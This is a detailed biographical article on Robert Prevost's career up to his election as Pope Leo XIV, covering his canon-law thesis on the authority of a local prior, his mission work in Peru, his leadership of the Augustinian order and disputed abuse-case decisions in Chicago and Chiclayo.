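# Robert Prevost's career up to his election as Pope Leo XIV

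## Mathematics, vows and canon law, 1955–1987

Robert Francis Prevost, born in Chicago on 14 September 1955, became pope on 8 May 2025 and took the name Leo XIV. He is the first pope from the United States, the first with Peruvian citizenship and the first from the Order of Saint Augustine. Before his election he worked as a missionary in Peru, governed his order worldwide, led a Peruvian diocese and ran the Vatican department that handles the appointment of bishops. Most of those posts put him in charge of other priests. His one substantial publication before then, a doctoral thesis in Church law, deals with how a superior ought to govern.

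The Catholic Church has two lines of authority, and Prevost has worked in both. A bishop governs each diocese, or territory, while members of religious orders live under vows and answer to their own superiors. The Augustinians, an order of friars formally established in 1244, live in communities under the Rule of Saint Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. A prior heads a single house, a prior provincial heads a regional province, and a prior general, elected by an assembly called the general chapter, heads the whole order. The two lines often overlap. For example, a friar who is a priest obeys the prior of his house but needs the local bishop's authorisation to hear confessions. In Rome, the pope governs through the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration, which consists largely of departments called dicasteries. Canon law, the Church's legal system, determines who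 may make which decisions.

### Schooling and vows

The youngest of three brothers, Prevost grew up in Dolton, a suburb on Chicago's southern edge. His father was a teacher and later a school principal, his mother was a school librarian, and both were active in their parish.

At about fourteen, Prevost left home for Saint Augustine Seminary High School in Michigan, a school for boys considering the priesthood. He was one of 13 boys from an entering class of 43 who graduated in 1973. The Augustinian college he had planned to attend closed that year, so he went to Villanova, the order's university near Philadelphia. He earned a bachelor of science in mathematics there in 1977 and also took the philosophy courses required of future priests.

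The Vatican's *Biography of the Holy Father Leo XIV* gives the dates of Prevost's religious commitments. He entered the Augustinian novitiate, a trial period in the order, in St. Louis on 1 September 1977. He made his first vows of poverty, chastity and obedience on 2 September 1978 and his solemn vows, which bind for life, on 29 August 1981. Between the two he studied theology at Catholic Theological Union, a graduate school in Chicago. In September 1981 the order sent him to Rome to study canon law at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas. The Dominicans, another order of friars, run the university, usually called the Angelicum. Archbishop Jean Jadot ordained him a priest in Rome on 19 June 1982, in the chapel of the Augustinian college where Prevost was living. In 1984 he obtained the licentiate in canon law, the degree below the doctorate.

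Sources disagree on the name and date of his theology degree. The Vatican lists a licentiate in theology in 1981, while *Pope Francis & Papal Conclave*, a library guide from the College of the Holy Cross, lists a Master of Divinity in 1982. The guide is not very reliable on dates, since it also puts his first vows in 1981, three years late. It is probably right about the name, because American schools that train clergy normally award a Master of Divinity, and "licentiate" may be a Roman rendering of it. He may have finished his courses before leaving for Rome and received the degree afterwards, which would explain the one-year gap, but this is a guess without the school's own records.

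### What the mathematics amounts to

Prevost ended his formal study of mathematics at 21, with an undergraduate degree. While studying theology, he taught mathematics and physics at St. Rita of Cascia High School in Chicago. His advanced degrees are in theology and law, and the Vatican's account of his career includes no graduate study, research or post in mathematics or computing. His education therefore offers little support for the suggestion, made by some commentators since the election, that his mathematics degree gives him special standing on artificial intelligence.

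A mathematics student in the 1970s would normally have studied calculus and linear algebra, which machine learning still uses, so Leo may well follow a technical explanation of AI more easily than most bishops. That training does not make him an expert in how present systems behave or how they affect societies. When he connected his papal name with AI, he appealed to Leo XIII's teaching on workers and industry, not to his mathematical studies at Villanova.

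### The thesis on the local prior

One scholarly work is relevant to his career: *The Office and Authority of the Local Prior in the Order of Saint Augustine*, his 167-page thesis of 1987. Sources disagree about when he defended it. Earlier Vatican notes gave 1987, as did the publisher of the English edition in the Catholic University of America's *Catholic University Press to Publish Pope Leo XIV's Dissertation*. The current Vatican biography gives 1985 for the defence and 1987 for publication. The Catholic Register's *Catholic University of America Press to publish Pope Leo's dissertation* (2025) gives 1987 in the article and 1985 in the photo caption.

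The earlier date is better supported. Catholic News Agency, reporting an interview with the Angelicum's rector, Thomas Joseph White, says Prevost completed the doctorate in 1985. The Lamp's *The Education of Pope Leo XIV*, the introduction to the 2025 edition, gives the same year and attributes the delay in printing to his departure for Peru, where the order had assigned him to its mission at Chulucanas. In 1986, a year before the thesis came out, he published a fourteen-page article with nearly the same title, *The Office and Authority of the Local Augustinian Prior*. Pontifical faculties require a candidate to publish at least the main part of a thesis before receiving the doctorate, so 1987 may be the correct year for the degree itself.

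Prevost's topic, the duties and authority of the local prior, was one his own order had left unsettled, according to his introduction, which is available in Chinese in a Hong Kong edition, *奧斯定會會院院長的職務與權威* (2026). After the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that reformed much of Catholic practice between 1962 and 1965, every order had to revise its constitutions. The Augustinians approved theirs in 1968. The Church then replaced its code of canon law in 1983, raising the question of how the two fitted together. That year the prior general, Theodore Tack, listed the local prior's duties and authority among four subjects for the coming general chapter. A commission took up the subject, but the chapter passed no final document. Prevost began his research, also in 1983, under José Manuel Castaño, a Dominican who had been one of the many advisers on the new code.

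The order's constitutions had only seven articles on the prior's office, but Prevost thought it deserved a full study because the local house is where Augustinians succeed or fail in living out their way of life. His study deals mainly with the law. It opens with two parts, on authority and on government in religious orders, and then analyzes the prior's office under the constitutions. The second half follows the Council's division of a priest's work into teaching, sanctifying and governing.

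Prevost first had to settle where a prior's authority comes from. *Freedom and authority in the Catholic Church* (Canaris, 2025) describes the two theories he chose between. The older one, which Prevost traced to the Jesuit theologian Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), treated the superior's power as something like a parent's over a child, grounded in natural law and arising from the will of the members, who gave themselves to the order and promised to obey. Prevost rejected this theory and argued that the prior holds jurisdiction, a public power of government that the Church confers when it approves an order and its constitutions. He relied on canon 618 of the 1983 code, under which superiors exercise a power "received from God through the ministry of the Church". On this view, the prior does not own his authority, nor do the friars create it by consenting to it.

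Prevost derived limits on the use of authority from its source. Citing the constitutions, he described the prior's position as "not an office of power, but of fraternal love", in a passage that National Catholic Register's *How Leo XIV's Rarely-Seen Thesis Sheds Light on His Vision* reproduces. He also wrote that "the substance of the office of the superior is to obey". A prior has to find out what God wants for the community before he can ask anyone to do it. Since the Holy Spirit may give insight to any of the friars, discernment is "in no way reserved to the superior" and has to take place in dialogue. The prior still has to decide, but he consults the friars for this religious reason, not because those who live under a decision have a democratic right to make it.

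Graham, Dias and Horowitz (2025), in *Pope Leo on Power and Authority in His Doctoral Dissertation*, found that Prevost was preoccupied with the misuse of authority, a concern he took from Augustine's writing on the human lust for domination. In the dissertation's introduction, he conceded that superiors had abused their power before the Second Vatican Council, sometimes seriously, and that an extreme reaction was understandable. But he was also wary of that reaction, and described a new individualism in which the community existed to help its members fulfil themselves, whereas members had once formed themselves to serve the common good.

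Prevost's best-known lines on this subject come from the introduction, where he summarizes an address that Pope Paul VI gave in 1970 to the Roman Rota, a Church court. Paul was answering Catholics who set the freedom of the Gospel against law and authority. Canaris and the Register both quote Prevost as writing that authority is "received from above", and the Register adds a sentence on freedom and law as values that people must integrate. The wording is largely Paul's, though Prevost clearly shared the position. He also argued from canon 618 that authority comes from above. Christian reported in *Catholic University of America Press to publish Pope Leo's dissertation* that Prevost gave law a positive role as well, that of helping a community turn its spiritual purpose into a way of living.

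### What a prior may decide alone

Decisions to relax a rule of the house show how the law divides the work. This example uses the current constitutions of the Order of Saint Augustine, which are later than the text Prevost analysed.

Suppose the friars have a rule that everyone attends a common exercise in the morning, and one friar has been up all night with a sick man. The prior can excuse him on his own authority if there is a just cause. To excuse the whole house that morning, the prior needs the consent of his council, a group of at most four friars who advise him. Moving the exercise to the evening permanently would change the daily schedule, so he would need the express consent of the house chapter, the meeting of the friars with voting rights, by an absolute majority of valid votes. He cannot dispense from laws on the structure and government of the order unless the constitutions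 expressly give him that power.

A prior has the most discretion when making allowances for one man, and the least when changing the life the whole community shares. Prevost discussed the same two bodies, the council and the chapter. According to The Lamp, he gave the council more weight in government but held that both the prior and the council must consult the chapter. The prior makes the final decision in many matters, though in some the law requires him to win a vote first.

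Other rules protect the friars from a prior who listens selectively. He may not press a friar to reveal the state of his conscience, and ordinarily he should not hear the confessions of the men he governs. Under the current constitutions he normally serves four years and may serve one more term in the same house, and higher superiors must visit regularly and hear every friar privately and in the group. Prevost wanted consultation to begin before the appointment, with the prior provincial asking the community about a candidate. He wrote that authority is "relational" and thought it useless to appoint a man who could not get on with the others.

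### Law or listening

Few people had read the thesis before May 2025. Canaris found that the library of the University of Sydney, where he teaches, held the only copy in the southern hemisphere. Journalists and scholars had already consulted the surviving copies for clues about the new pope when the Catholic University of America published the English edition in October 2025.

The Register's commentator, who read a copy of the thesis obtained through Villanova, saw Prevost as a lawyer. He cited Prevost's closing remark that he had "intentionally" emphasised the juridical side of the prior's office. He expected Leo to bring "ordered collaboration" to synodality, Pope Francis's programme of governing the Church through consultation and shared discernment, which he thought Francis had left looser. Canaris gave more attention to what Prevost called a "theology of listening", in which the prior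 and the friars together work out what the Spirit is asking of them. Canaris thinks this partly anticipates Francis.

The two readings are closer than their emphases suggest. Canaris also found that Prevost placed listening within an institutional view of power, and he too predicted a steadier papacy than Francis's. The passage on listening supports the institutional view, because Prevost offered it as a framework for understanding the authority of the chapter, a body with a membership and voting rules. The text therefore somewhat favors the legal reading, provided that reading treats the duty to consult as part of the law. The text gives much weaker support for the contrast with Francis, since Prevost wrote it almost three decades before Francis became pope and was not answering him.

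It is unclear how far the thesis applies to a pope. White told Catholic News Agency that its vision could be extended to bishops and even to the papacy. The Lamp's introduction makes a similar suggestion but warns against predicting a pontificate from a student's work, since Paul VI had also trained in canon law and his early studies do not explain what he later did. The two offices also differ, even if the same theology informs both. A prior lives with the men he governs, leaves after a few years and sometimes needs their votes, whereas a pope has no fixed term and does not legally need any chapter's consent.

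## Missionary in Peru and head of the Augustinians, 1985–2013

Prevost had intended to stay in Rome after his ordination, but a car accident in Peru changed his plans. According to *The Making of the First American Pope* (Elie, 2026), four priests were driving from Lima back to the Augustinian mission at Chulucanas in March 1984 when their car overturned, killing two and seriously injuring the other two. The order asked Prevost to join the mission, and he arrived in 1985.

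### Chulucanas

Chulucanas is a small town in the Andean foothills of northern Peru, and the mission also served several dozen villages along dirt roads. In 1983, months of torrential rain during an El Niño had destroyed roads, bridges and two thousand homes. Pope Paul VI had entrusted the area to the Augustinians in 1964 as a territorial prelature, a mission territory organized much like a diocese but not yet one. Its bishop, John McNabb, was an Augustinian who had been principal of Mendel, the Chicago high school where Prevost's mother had worked.

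The Vatican lists Prevost as assistant priest at the cathedral there and chancellor of the prelature. A chancellor draws up and authenticates a bishop's official documents and keeps the archive. Prevost also advised McNabb on canon law, and in his first year he spent much of his time getting food and other aid to the flooded villages.

The prelature of Chulucanas was preparing to become a diocese. eNCA's *Peru, the country that shaped Leo's path to pope* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says the Augustinian order gave Prevost the task of working on that change. *America* (2025), a Jesuit magazine, says he helped set up the diocese after its promotion. AFP's version fits the dates better, because Rome made Chulucanas a diocese only in December 1988, when Prevost was already living in Trujillo.

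Two months after arriving, he caught typhoid fever and was hospitalized for the first time in his life. He later told Elise Ann Allen, a Rome correspondent for the Catholic news site Crux, that the illness settled his doubts about being there because he had now seen what people needed. Allen (2026) published his first interview as pope in *Pope Leo XIV*, and much of what he has said about these years comes from it. She is a friendly source who said in a podcast episode, Of This World's *Pope Leo XIV*, that she had known him since 2018 and had him to dinner in 2024. In the interview, he was also recalling events from three or four decades earlier.

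His first stay in Peru was short. He returned to the United States in 1986, according to AFP, or in 1987, according to the Vatican. He worked near Chicago as his province's director of vocations and of missions. According to Allen, the province wanted to keep him there to train its recruits, but the Peruvian mission asked for him back.

### Four jobs in Trujillo

In 1988 Prevost took charge of the order's first joint formation house in Peru, in Trujillo, a coastal city of more than 400,000 people. Formation is the years of training that lead a candidate to solemn vows. Its candidates came from three vicariates, or regional missions, at Chulucanas, Iquitos and Apurímac. The aim was to draw Peruvians into the order at a time when few young Americans were joining it. William Lego, a priest who has known Prevost since 1966, told Elie that the goal of a true missionary is "to put yourself out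 of a job".

Prevost became prior of the house a year after publishing his thesis on the office of local prior, and he held the post until 1992. His position was unusual because many of the men he governed were also his students. He was director of formation until 1998 and, from 1993, was also responsible for the friars who had made first vows but not yet solemn ones.

Five mornings a week, Prevost drove a dozen of them by minibus to the archdiocesan seminary, where he taught canon law, moral theology and patristics, the study of early Christian writers. He became the seminary's director of studies and, for a time, its acting rector, although it did not belong to his order.

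His third job was as the archdiocese's judicial vicar, a bishop's chief judge. Universidad Austral's *Biography of Robert Francis Prevost* dates this work to 1989–1998. Cases in a diocesan court are usually requests to declare a marriage null. Prevost also sat on the college of consultors, a group of priests whom the bishop must consult on certain decisions and who elect a temporary administrator if the diocese loses its bishop.

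At weekends he worked in two parishes. He was parish priest of Our Lady Mother of the Church from 1988 to 1999, and from 1992 he also ran Our Lady of Montserrat. The Augustinian (2025), a magazine of the order in the United States, says he helped to establish one of the two in a poor neighborhood. The friars divided the sprawling parishes into small zones and made a lay team in each responsible for prayer, outreach and community life. Allen later told America magazine that Prevost had given particular responsibility to women, and that the Augustinians in Latin America had practiced synodality for decades before the rest of the Church took it up. The comparison is only partly fair, because under canon law the parish priest still answered for the whole parish and could overrule a team. The zones were therefore closer to the consultation Prevost described in his thesis than to self-government.

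Later accounts credit the training program with bringing Peruvians into the priesthood and into leadership in the order. They seldom give numbers, so it is hard to say how many of the students in the minibus became friars for life. Peruvians did not quickly replace the mission's Americans. According to the Augustinians' *Former Prior General Ordained Bishop in Peru*, the bishop of Chulucanas in 2014 was Daniel Turley, an American friar who had told Prevost about the place when Prevost was a theology student. This is only a rough indication, because the pope, not the order, chooses bishops. There was also some resentment of foreigners. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo critic now says her lawyer might have had secret agenda* cites an anonymous source who described one former friar's long hostility to the non-Peruvian Augustinians, including Prevost, though this is little evidence of how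 other friars felt.

### Insurgency and state violence

Prevost worked in Trujillo during Peru's internal war. Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency founded in 1969 by the philosophy teacher Abimael Guzmán, was trying to overthrow the state, and a second armed group, the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, was fighting its own campaign. The economy had collapsed, with inflation reaching 7,000 percent under President Alan García. Alberto Fujimori, who succeeded García in 1990, became increasingly authoritarian. His security forces also killed civilians, and he later went to prison for their human rights violations.

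In August 1991 Shining Path murdered three foreign priests, two Poles and an Italian, in Ancash, the region south of the one that includes Trujillo. AFP reports that the Augustinian order suggested that its foreign friars leave Peru and offered Prevost a bodyguard. He declined. "I don't look like the typical gringo," he told Allen, explaining that his complexion was a little darker, and said he thought it important to stay with the people the friars were serving. In December 2015, by then a bishop, he took part in the Mass at which the Church beatified the three priests, a step that normally comes before sainthood.

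Allen gave a different date on the podcast, placing the threats, the friars' withdrawal from remote villages and their debate with the Chicago province about evacuation in 1985, Prevost's first year in Peru. The friars may well have had this debate more than once, but she was speaking off the cuff, and she also said that foreign missionaries had recently died, which fits 1991 better. She described staying as a decision the missionaries made together. Prevost also spoke of it as something "we did", so the refusal of the bodyguard is the only part of the story that is his alone.

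The friars wanted to stay out of party politics without keeping quiet about abuses by the state. According to Allen, Prevost encouraged young Augustinians who wanted to join demonstrations, provided they went to support people and not a party. The demonstrators wanted a truth commission, which Peru set up in 2001, after Fujimori had fallen and Prevost had left. Some profiles misdate to these years things that Prevost did later as a bishop. In 2017 he called on Fujimori to apologize to his victims, and he organized help for Venezuelan migrants, who did not arrive in large numbers until about then.

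The Church in Peru was divided, mainly over liberation theology. The Peruvian priest Gustavo Gutiérrez had founded this movement, which interprets the Gospel from the standpoint of the poor. Pope John Paul II opposed its Marxist tendencies, and Elie reports that the Vatican replaced progressive Peruvian bishops until conservatives led six of the country's seven archdioceses. John Lydon, a friar who lived with Prevost in Trujillo, told Elie that almost all the Augustinians there viewed Gutiérrez favorably. Prevost told Allen that he was not "extreme", though he praised Gutiérrez's approach and called the Marxist label "erroneous and incomplete". He gave that interview in 2025, when the argument had cooled, so it is weaker evidence of what he said publicly in the 1990s.

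### Provincial in Chicago and the Ray case

The Chicago province elected Prevost prior provincial in 1998, and he took office on 8 March 1999. Some profiles date the election to 1999, probably because he took office that year. The province mainly covered the American Midwest and Canada. A prior provincial assigns friars to houses, visits them and deals with accusations against them. The decision from this period that people still dispute concerned a diocesan priest, over whom a prior provincial has no authority.

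James Ray belonged to the Archdiocese of Chicago. Anderson Advocates' *Fr. James M. Ray* (2019), a timeline by a law firm that represents abuse victims, traces his case through the archdiocese's files. Two people accused him in the spring of 1990, and that October he signed an agreement restricting his ministry. The archdiocese removed him from parish work in November 1991 but gave him other work, eventually at Catholic Charities, on condition that he not be alone with minors. In November 1999 its review board found reasonable cause to suspect him of sexual misconduct with another minor. The Illinois attorney general's 2023 report counted 13 accusers, with abuse dating from 1974 to 1991, but no court has convicted him.

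In 2000 Ray needed a new place to live. Wiering (2025), in *Docs show decision to move accused priest to Augustinian friary in 2000*, traced the search through the archdiocese's correspondence. The review board first rejected a parish rectory, apparently because it was attached to a school. In July two archdiocesan officials met Ray and the prior, James Thompson, at St. John Stone Friary, an Augustinian house in Chicago's Hyde Park. Thompson was a trained counselor who had worked at a treatment center for clergy. The officials explained Ray's history and the rules for supervising him, and discussed a rent of $400 to $500 a month, which the archdiocese would pay. According to the memo of the meeting, Thompson would recommend Ray to the provincial, and Ray could move in seven to ten days after "the Provincial's acceptance". In September an official wrote to Cardinal Francis George, the archbishop,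 on the review board's behalf, recommending the friary and saying there was "no school in the immediate area". George approved the recommendation.

She was wrong. St. Thomas the Apostle, a Catholic grade school supervised by the archdiocese, was two minutes' walk away. Herguth (2021), who first drew attention to the placement in the Chicago Sun-Times, also found a day care center next to the friary. Apparently no one told the school about Ray. The archdiocese let him officiate at weddings and baptisms while he lived at the friary. He moved out in 2002, when the American bishops adopted stricter national rules known as the Dallas Charter and the archdiocese withdrew him from public ministry. The Church removed him from the priesthood in 2012. No one has accused him of abusing anyone during his two years at the friary.

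The dispute is over how much of this Prevost decided. The day after the papal election, the Augustinians' lawyer, Michael Airdo, said in a statement that the placement was "an accommodation" to Cardinal George (Herguth 2025, *Chicago Augustinians defend their longtime member, the new pope*). He said that Prevost's role was to accept a paying guest and that the prior of the house had "exclusive control" over new residents. The archdiocese also says that it made the placement, under its published policies at the time, and that it was responsible for judging the distance to schools. An Augustinian speaking on background said in a Crux report that the archdiocese wanted this house because its superior could watch Ray more closely (cited in *Pope Leo XIV and the abuse crisis*, 2025).

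The Survivors Network of those Abused by Priests (SNAP) also holds Prevost responsible. In March 2025 it complained to the Vatican that he had approved the move knowing of the danger, and had endangered the school's pupils by not warning the school. Ray has also said that Prevost gave him permission. He told Herguth and Washburn (2025), in *Ex-priest accused of molesting kids*, that the archdiocese had asked around for housing and only the Augustinians had responded, which makes it seem less likely that George pressured them. But Ray never met Prevost, and was relying on the paperwork and on what he thought Thompson had told him.

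The files support the archdiocese's statement that it proposed and approved the placement. They contradict the claim that the prior had exclusive control, since the July memo made the move depend on the provincial. The public files contain no letter from Prevost, so his consent is an inference, though a strong one because Ray did move in. What Prevost knew about the school is less certain, but he probably knew it was there, since it opened in 1886 and Elie says Prevost lived at St. John Stone as a theology student.

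The archdiocese supervised Ray and the school and was best placed to give a warning, so it bears most of the responsibility. Prevost could still have refused, and the bishops' later standards suggest that he should have. Cardinal Blase Cupich, who became archbishop in 2014, said that the friary was not appropriate for priests accused of abuse, according to The Pillar's *Vatican congregation member allowed priest accused of child abuse to live near Catholic school* (2021).

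### Governing the order from Rome

Prevost left Chicago in 2001, when the order's general chapter elected him prior general. The chapter includes province heads and delegates elected by the friars, so his fellow superiors had a large say in the choice. The next ordinary chapter re-elected him in 2007 for a second six-year term.

The Augustinian order is small for the number of countries it covers, with an average of only 50 or 60 friars in each. AsiaNews' *Prevost* gives a total of more than 2,500 members in 50 countries, and Aleteia's *Interview with Pope Leo XIV’s successor as Augustinian prior* (2025) gives 3,000 in about as many. Both articles were published after Prevost's election as pope, so the numbers may have been different when he led the order.

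Canon law gives the head of an order authority over all its provinces, houses and members, but he has to use it as the order's constitutions prescribe, and the general chapter ranks above him. He can visit any house and require a provincial to answer for his actions. Changing the constitutions takes a vote of the chapter and the approval of the Holy See. To expel a friar, Prevost had to put the case to his council for a secret vote, and in those years the Holy See had to confirm the decision. Provincials handled most daily government, including most accusations of abuse.

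Visiting friars was a large part of the job. The Archdiocese of Mercedes-Luján (2026), in Argentina, says that Prevost visited more than 40 countries in twelve years. A fellow Augustinian writes in The Sacred Heart Messenger's *An Augustinian Pope* (2025) that Prevost regularly visited all fifty or so countries where the order works, which may be an exaggeration. In *'The Pope seeks dialogue and reconciliation'*, Martin Juarez, his general secretary throughout both terms, describes him as collaborative, open to differing views and slower than Pope Francis to say what he thinks. Juarez wrote this as an admirer after the conclave, though Allen also describes Prevost as slow and methodical.

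Airdo, a lawyer for the Augustinians, said in a statement that under Prevost the order required all its territorial units to adopt protocols for preventing abuse and responding to accusations, years before general Church law did. Airdo also said that the order held a course on child protection for all its major superiors in 2010. Hans Zollner, a Jesuit expert on abuse who dealt with Prevost in Rome, gave some outside support for these claims. He told Wiering's news agency that Prevost "was willing to learn more" about both safeguarding and Church procedure.

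Herguth points out that the Midwest Augustinians published a list of credibly accused clergy only in 2024, under public pressure, although victims had asked for such lists and many Church bodies had produced them. If Airdo is right about the protocols, Prevost could impose a requirement on every province when he thought it important, so it is not very convincing to reply that a list was the province's business.

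America, summarizing an interview with Allen, also says that as prior general he "confronted corruption within his religious order". The summary gives no place, names or sums, so it is impossible to tell whether he uncovered a serious fraud or put one province's accounts in order. The episode should therefore carry little weight in judging his record.

### Disagreements with Cardinal Bergoglio

On his travels, Prevost met Jorge Bergoglio, then archbishop of Buenos Aires. He made a brief first visit to Argentina in 2002 and a much longer one in 2004 for a congress on Saint Augustine, during which he and Bergoglio celebrated Mass together in the church of San Agustín.

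Catholic News Agency (2025) reports that at a ceremony in March 2023, Prevost told the Peruvian bishops with a smile that he and Bergoglio "weren't always in agreement", but would not say why. He added that when Bergoglio became Pope Francis in 2013, he had told some of his brothers that this was very good, and thanked God that he himself would never be a bishop.

According to later reports, at least one disagreement was over the assignment of a particular Augustinian friar, and Prevost got his way. He has not confirmed this, but it is plausible because canon law makes such conflicts likely. A bishop who wants a friar for a post in his diocese needs the agreement of the friar's superior. Either can later end the appointment without the other's consent, but must inform him first.

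Prevost and Francis were on good terms by the time Prevost left office as head of the Augustinians. In August 2013 Francis agreed to celebrate Mass at the order's basilica in Rome for the opening of the chapter that would choose Prevost's successor. "Bob nearly fell over," another friar, Anthony Banks, recalled in Deccan Herald's *Long before their ascensions, Francis and Leo were friends*, since popes rarely have time for such events. At the Mass, Prevost called the new pope "a great gift". The chapter elected Alejandro Moral Antón, and in October Prevost returned to Chicago. In the province he had once led, he again directed the training of young friars and served as deputy to the provincial.

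## Bishop of Chiclayo, 2014–2023

Prevost spent about a year in Chicago before Pope Francis sent him back to Peru. On 3 November 2014 Francis put him in charge of the diocese of Chiclayo, a coastal city about 200 kilometers north of Trujillo. He stayed until 2023, when Francis called him to the Vatican.

### An appointment in two steps

The choice of a bishop normally starts with the nuncio, the pope's ambassador, who asks about possible candidates and sends Rome three names with his recommendation. The Vatican's department for bishops examines the candidates, and the pope may pick one of them or someone else. James Patrick Green, an American archbishop, was the nuncio who proposed Prevost.

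Prevost could not become bishop of Chiclayo at once, because a 1980 agreement between Peru and the Holy See requires diocesan bishops to be Peruvian citizens. Francis therefore made him apostolic administrator, which allowed him to run the diocese without being its bishop. Francis also made him titular bishop of Sufar, an extinct North African diocese, so that he would have a bishop's rank in the meantime. According to the Vatican biography, Green ordained him bishop in Chiclayo's cathedral on 12 December 2014, he became a Peruvian citizen on 24 August 2015, and Francis named him bishop of Chiclayo on 26 September.

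Priests of Opus Dei had staffed much of the diocese for decades, and its two previous bishops were also associated with the group. Opus Dei is a Catholic institution, founded in Spain, that teaches people to seek holiness in ordinary work, and it is usually considered conservative. Prevost came from an order with different sympathies, but he kept the existing clergy and worked with them. He had little choice, since a bishop cannot quickly replace his parish priests. His communications director, Fidel Purisaca, recalled that he ate breakfast with his fellow priests every day after prayers.

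### Floods, oxygen and migrants

Purisaca was speaking to the Associated Press on the day of Prevost's election. In *Prevost, now Pope Leo XIV, known as the ‘saint of the north’* (Briceño and Winfield, 2025), people recalled him wading through mud to bring help after torrential rains. The article does not date the floods, but northern Peru had disastrous ones in 2017 and again in March 2023, just before he left.

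During the Covid-19 pandemic, Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world, and its hospitals ran short of oxygen. Prevost led a campaign to buy an oxygen plant for the region. Janinna Sesa, who worked for the Church charity Caritas, said he found enough money for two. The nickname in the article's title comes from Alexander Lam, a Peruvian Augustinian, who said even the country's bishops used it. These accounts come from friends and colleagues speaking on a day of celebration, but the oxygen plants are a concrete result.

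Peru took in more than a million Venezuelans in these years. Prevost's diocese set up a commission to help migrants and victims of trafficking, including women forced into prostitution. It set up another on ecology, in line with *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, whose teaching Prevost supported. It is unclear how many people either commission reached.

In March 2018 the Peruvian bishops elected Prevost second vice-president of their conference, where he also chaired the commission on culture and education and sat on the economic council. In April 2020 Francis made him apostolic administrator of Callao, the port next to Lima, while he remained bishop of Chiclayo. The two are roughly 770 kilometers apart and Peru was in lockdown, so he must have governed Callao largely from a distance at first. Francis also made him a member of the Vatican departments for clergy (2019)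 and bishops (2020).

### Fujimori and the right to protest

In December 2017 President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski pardoned Alberto Fujimori, who was serving 25 years for killings by a military death squad. Fujimori then asked Peruvians for forgiveness in general terms. Prevost replied publicly that it would be better if Fujimori apologized personally for the injustices he had been convicted of. The party of Fujimori's daughter Keiko controlled Congress, so the remark carried some political risk.

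Prevost also defended the right to protest, as he had with his students in Trujillo. During his last months in Chiclayo, security forces killed dozens of civilians in the unrest that followed Congress's removal of President Pedro Castillo in December 2022. Prevost did not side with the left on every issue. He opposed a government plan to teach about gender in schools, a common position among Peruvian bishops.

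### The complaint by three sisters

The main dispute about Prevost's time in Chiclayo is over two of his priests, Eleuterio Vásquez Gonzáles and Ricardo Yesquén. Ana María Quispe Díaz and her two sisters say that these men abused them as children. No civil or Church court has tried the accusations.

The fullest versions of Quispe's account are in Nagovitch and Domínguez (2025), *Victim in Peru abuse case used against the Pope speaks out*, and the National Catholic Reporter. She says that Yesquén kissed her on the mouth in about 2005, when she was nine, and that in 2007 Vásquez groped her in a bed they shared on an overnight trip. Her sisters also accuse Vásquez of abuse.

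Quispe first spoke to Prevost by phone in early 2020. She told both publications that he asked her forgiveness on behalf of the Church, encouraged her to go to the civil authorities and offered to go with her. Tareen (2025), in *Survivor of clergy sex abuse in Peru visits pope’s hometown*, gives a less favorable version, in which the call was about Vásquez and Quispe got no assurance that much could be done. Tareen is probably mistaken about the subject of the call, because the other accounts agree that it concerned Yesquén and that Quispe reported Vásquez only later.

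In April 2022 all three sisters met Prevost at his office. Quispe says he apologized again, encouraged a civil complaint and promised to ask Vásquez to leave his parish. He told them that Yesquén was seriously ill and no longer in contact with people. Quispe left the meeting impressed. Prevost then removed Vásquez as parish priest of Eten, and Vásquez went to live with his family in the highland province of Santa Cruz.

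The diocese says Prevost opened a preliminary inquiry and on 21 July 2022 sent the results to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department that handles abuse cases. In April 2023 he added the local prosecutor's finding that the case lacked corroborating evidence and was too old to prosecute. He left Chiclayo that month, and the dicastery closed the case about four months later.

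Sources disagree about why the case was closed. Crux's *Serious questions of credibility surround coverup allegations against new pope* (2025) attributes the closure to a lack of evidence. Giampiero Gambaro, a canon lawyer who later took over the case for the diocese, told the sisters that Rome had relied on the Peruvian time limit. InfoVaticana's *El instructor que llamó «tomadura de pelo» a la investigación de Prevost* (2026) contrasts that limit with the Church's own. The Church's limit runs for 20 years from the victim's eighteenth birthday, and the dicastery can waive it. Under that limit, even the eldest sister, who was 31 at the 2022 meeting, still had several years left.

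Quispe says nobody told her about any of this. She went public on social media in November 2023, when she realized that Vásquez was still celebrating Mass. The next month Guillermo Cornejo, who was running the diocese until a new bishop arrived, reopened the case and again asked Vásquez not to celebrate Mass.

Edinson Farfán, an Augustinian like Prevost, became bishop of Chiclayo in 2024 and appointed Gambaro to conduct the new proceeding. The proceeding never reached a verdict. On 23 April 2025 Gambaro told the sisters that Vásquez had asked to leave the priesthood and that it would therefore end. According to Conclave Watch's *New evidence shows Pope Leo XIV granted dispensation to accused Peruvian priest* (2025), Gambaro wrote to them in November 2025 that Vásquez had received his dispensation on 15 September. Conclave Watch is a project of SNAP, the survivors' group that also complained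 about the Ray case. Yesquén died in July 2026, aged 59, according to InfoVaticana's *Muere sin haber sido investigado Ricardo Yesquén* (2026), which cites local media. InfoVaticana is a conservative Spanish site and a persistent critic of Leo.

The case is therefore over for both priests without a finding on whether they abused the sisters. The diocese defended its conduct in a September 2024 statement, quoted in *Cardinal's former diocese denies claim of abuse cover-up*. The table compares the accounts on the main disputed points.

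| Question | Complainants | Diocese and Prevost | Other reporting and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Prevost investigate Vásquez? | No, and nobody informed them of an inquiry. | Yes. He sent the results to Rome in July 2022. | In a recording that Conclave Watch released, Gambaro called the inquiry a "joke" and said Vásquez had faced practically no questions. |
| Did Prevost bar Vásquez from public ministry? | No. Vásquez continued to say Mass. | Yes. | The National Catholic Reporter found posts showing Vásquez celebrating Mass alongside Prevost in March 2023. |
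| Did Vásquez admit the acts? | Yes. Gambaro told them that Vásquez did not consider them a crime. | No, never, according to the 2024 statement. | InfoVaticana says Cornejo had publicly reported an admission. |
| Did Prevost investigate Yesquén? | No. | Yesquén was too ill to defend himself and had not ministered for years. | InfoVaticana says diocesan publications listed him as an assistant priest until at least January 2023. |
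| Did the sisters get proper support? | No. A priest studying psychology gave them mostly spiritual help. | Prevost says he offered psychological and legal support. | Nagovitch and Domínguez saw a letter in which the diocese refused further payments for therapy without invoices. |

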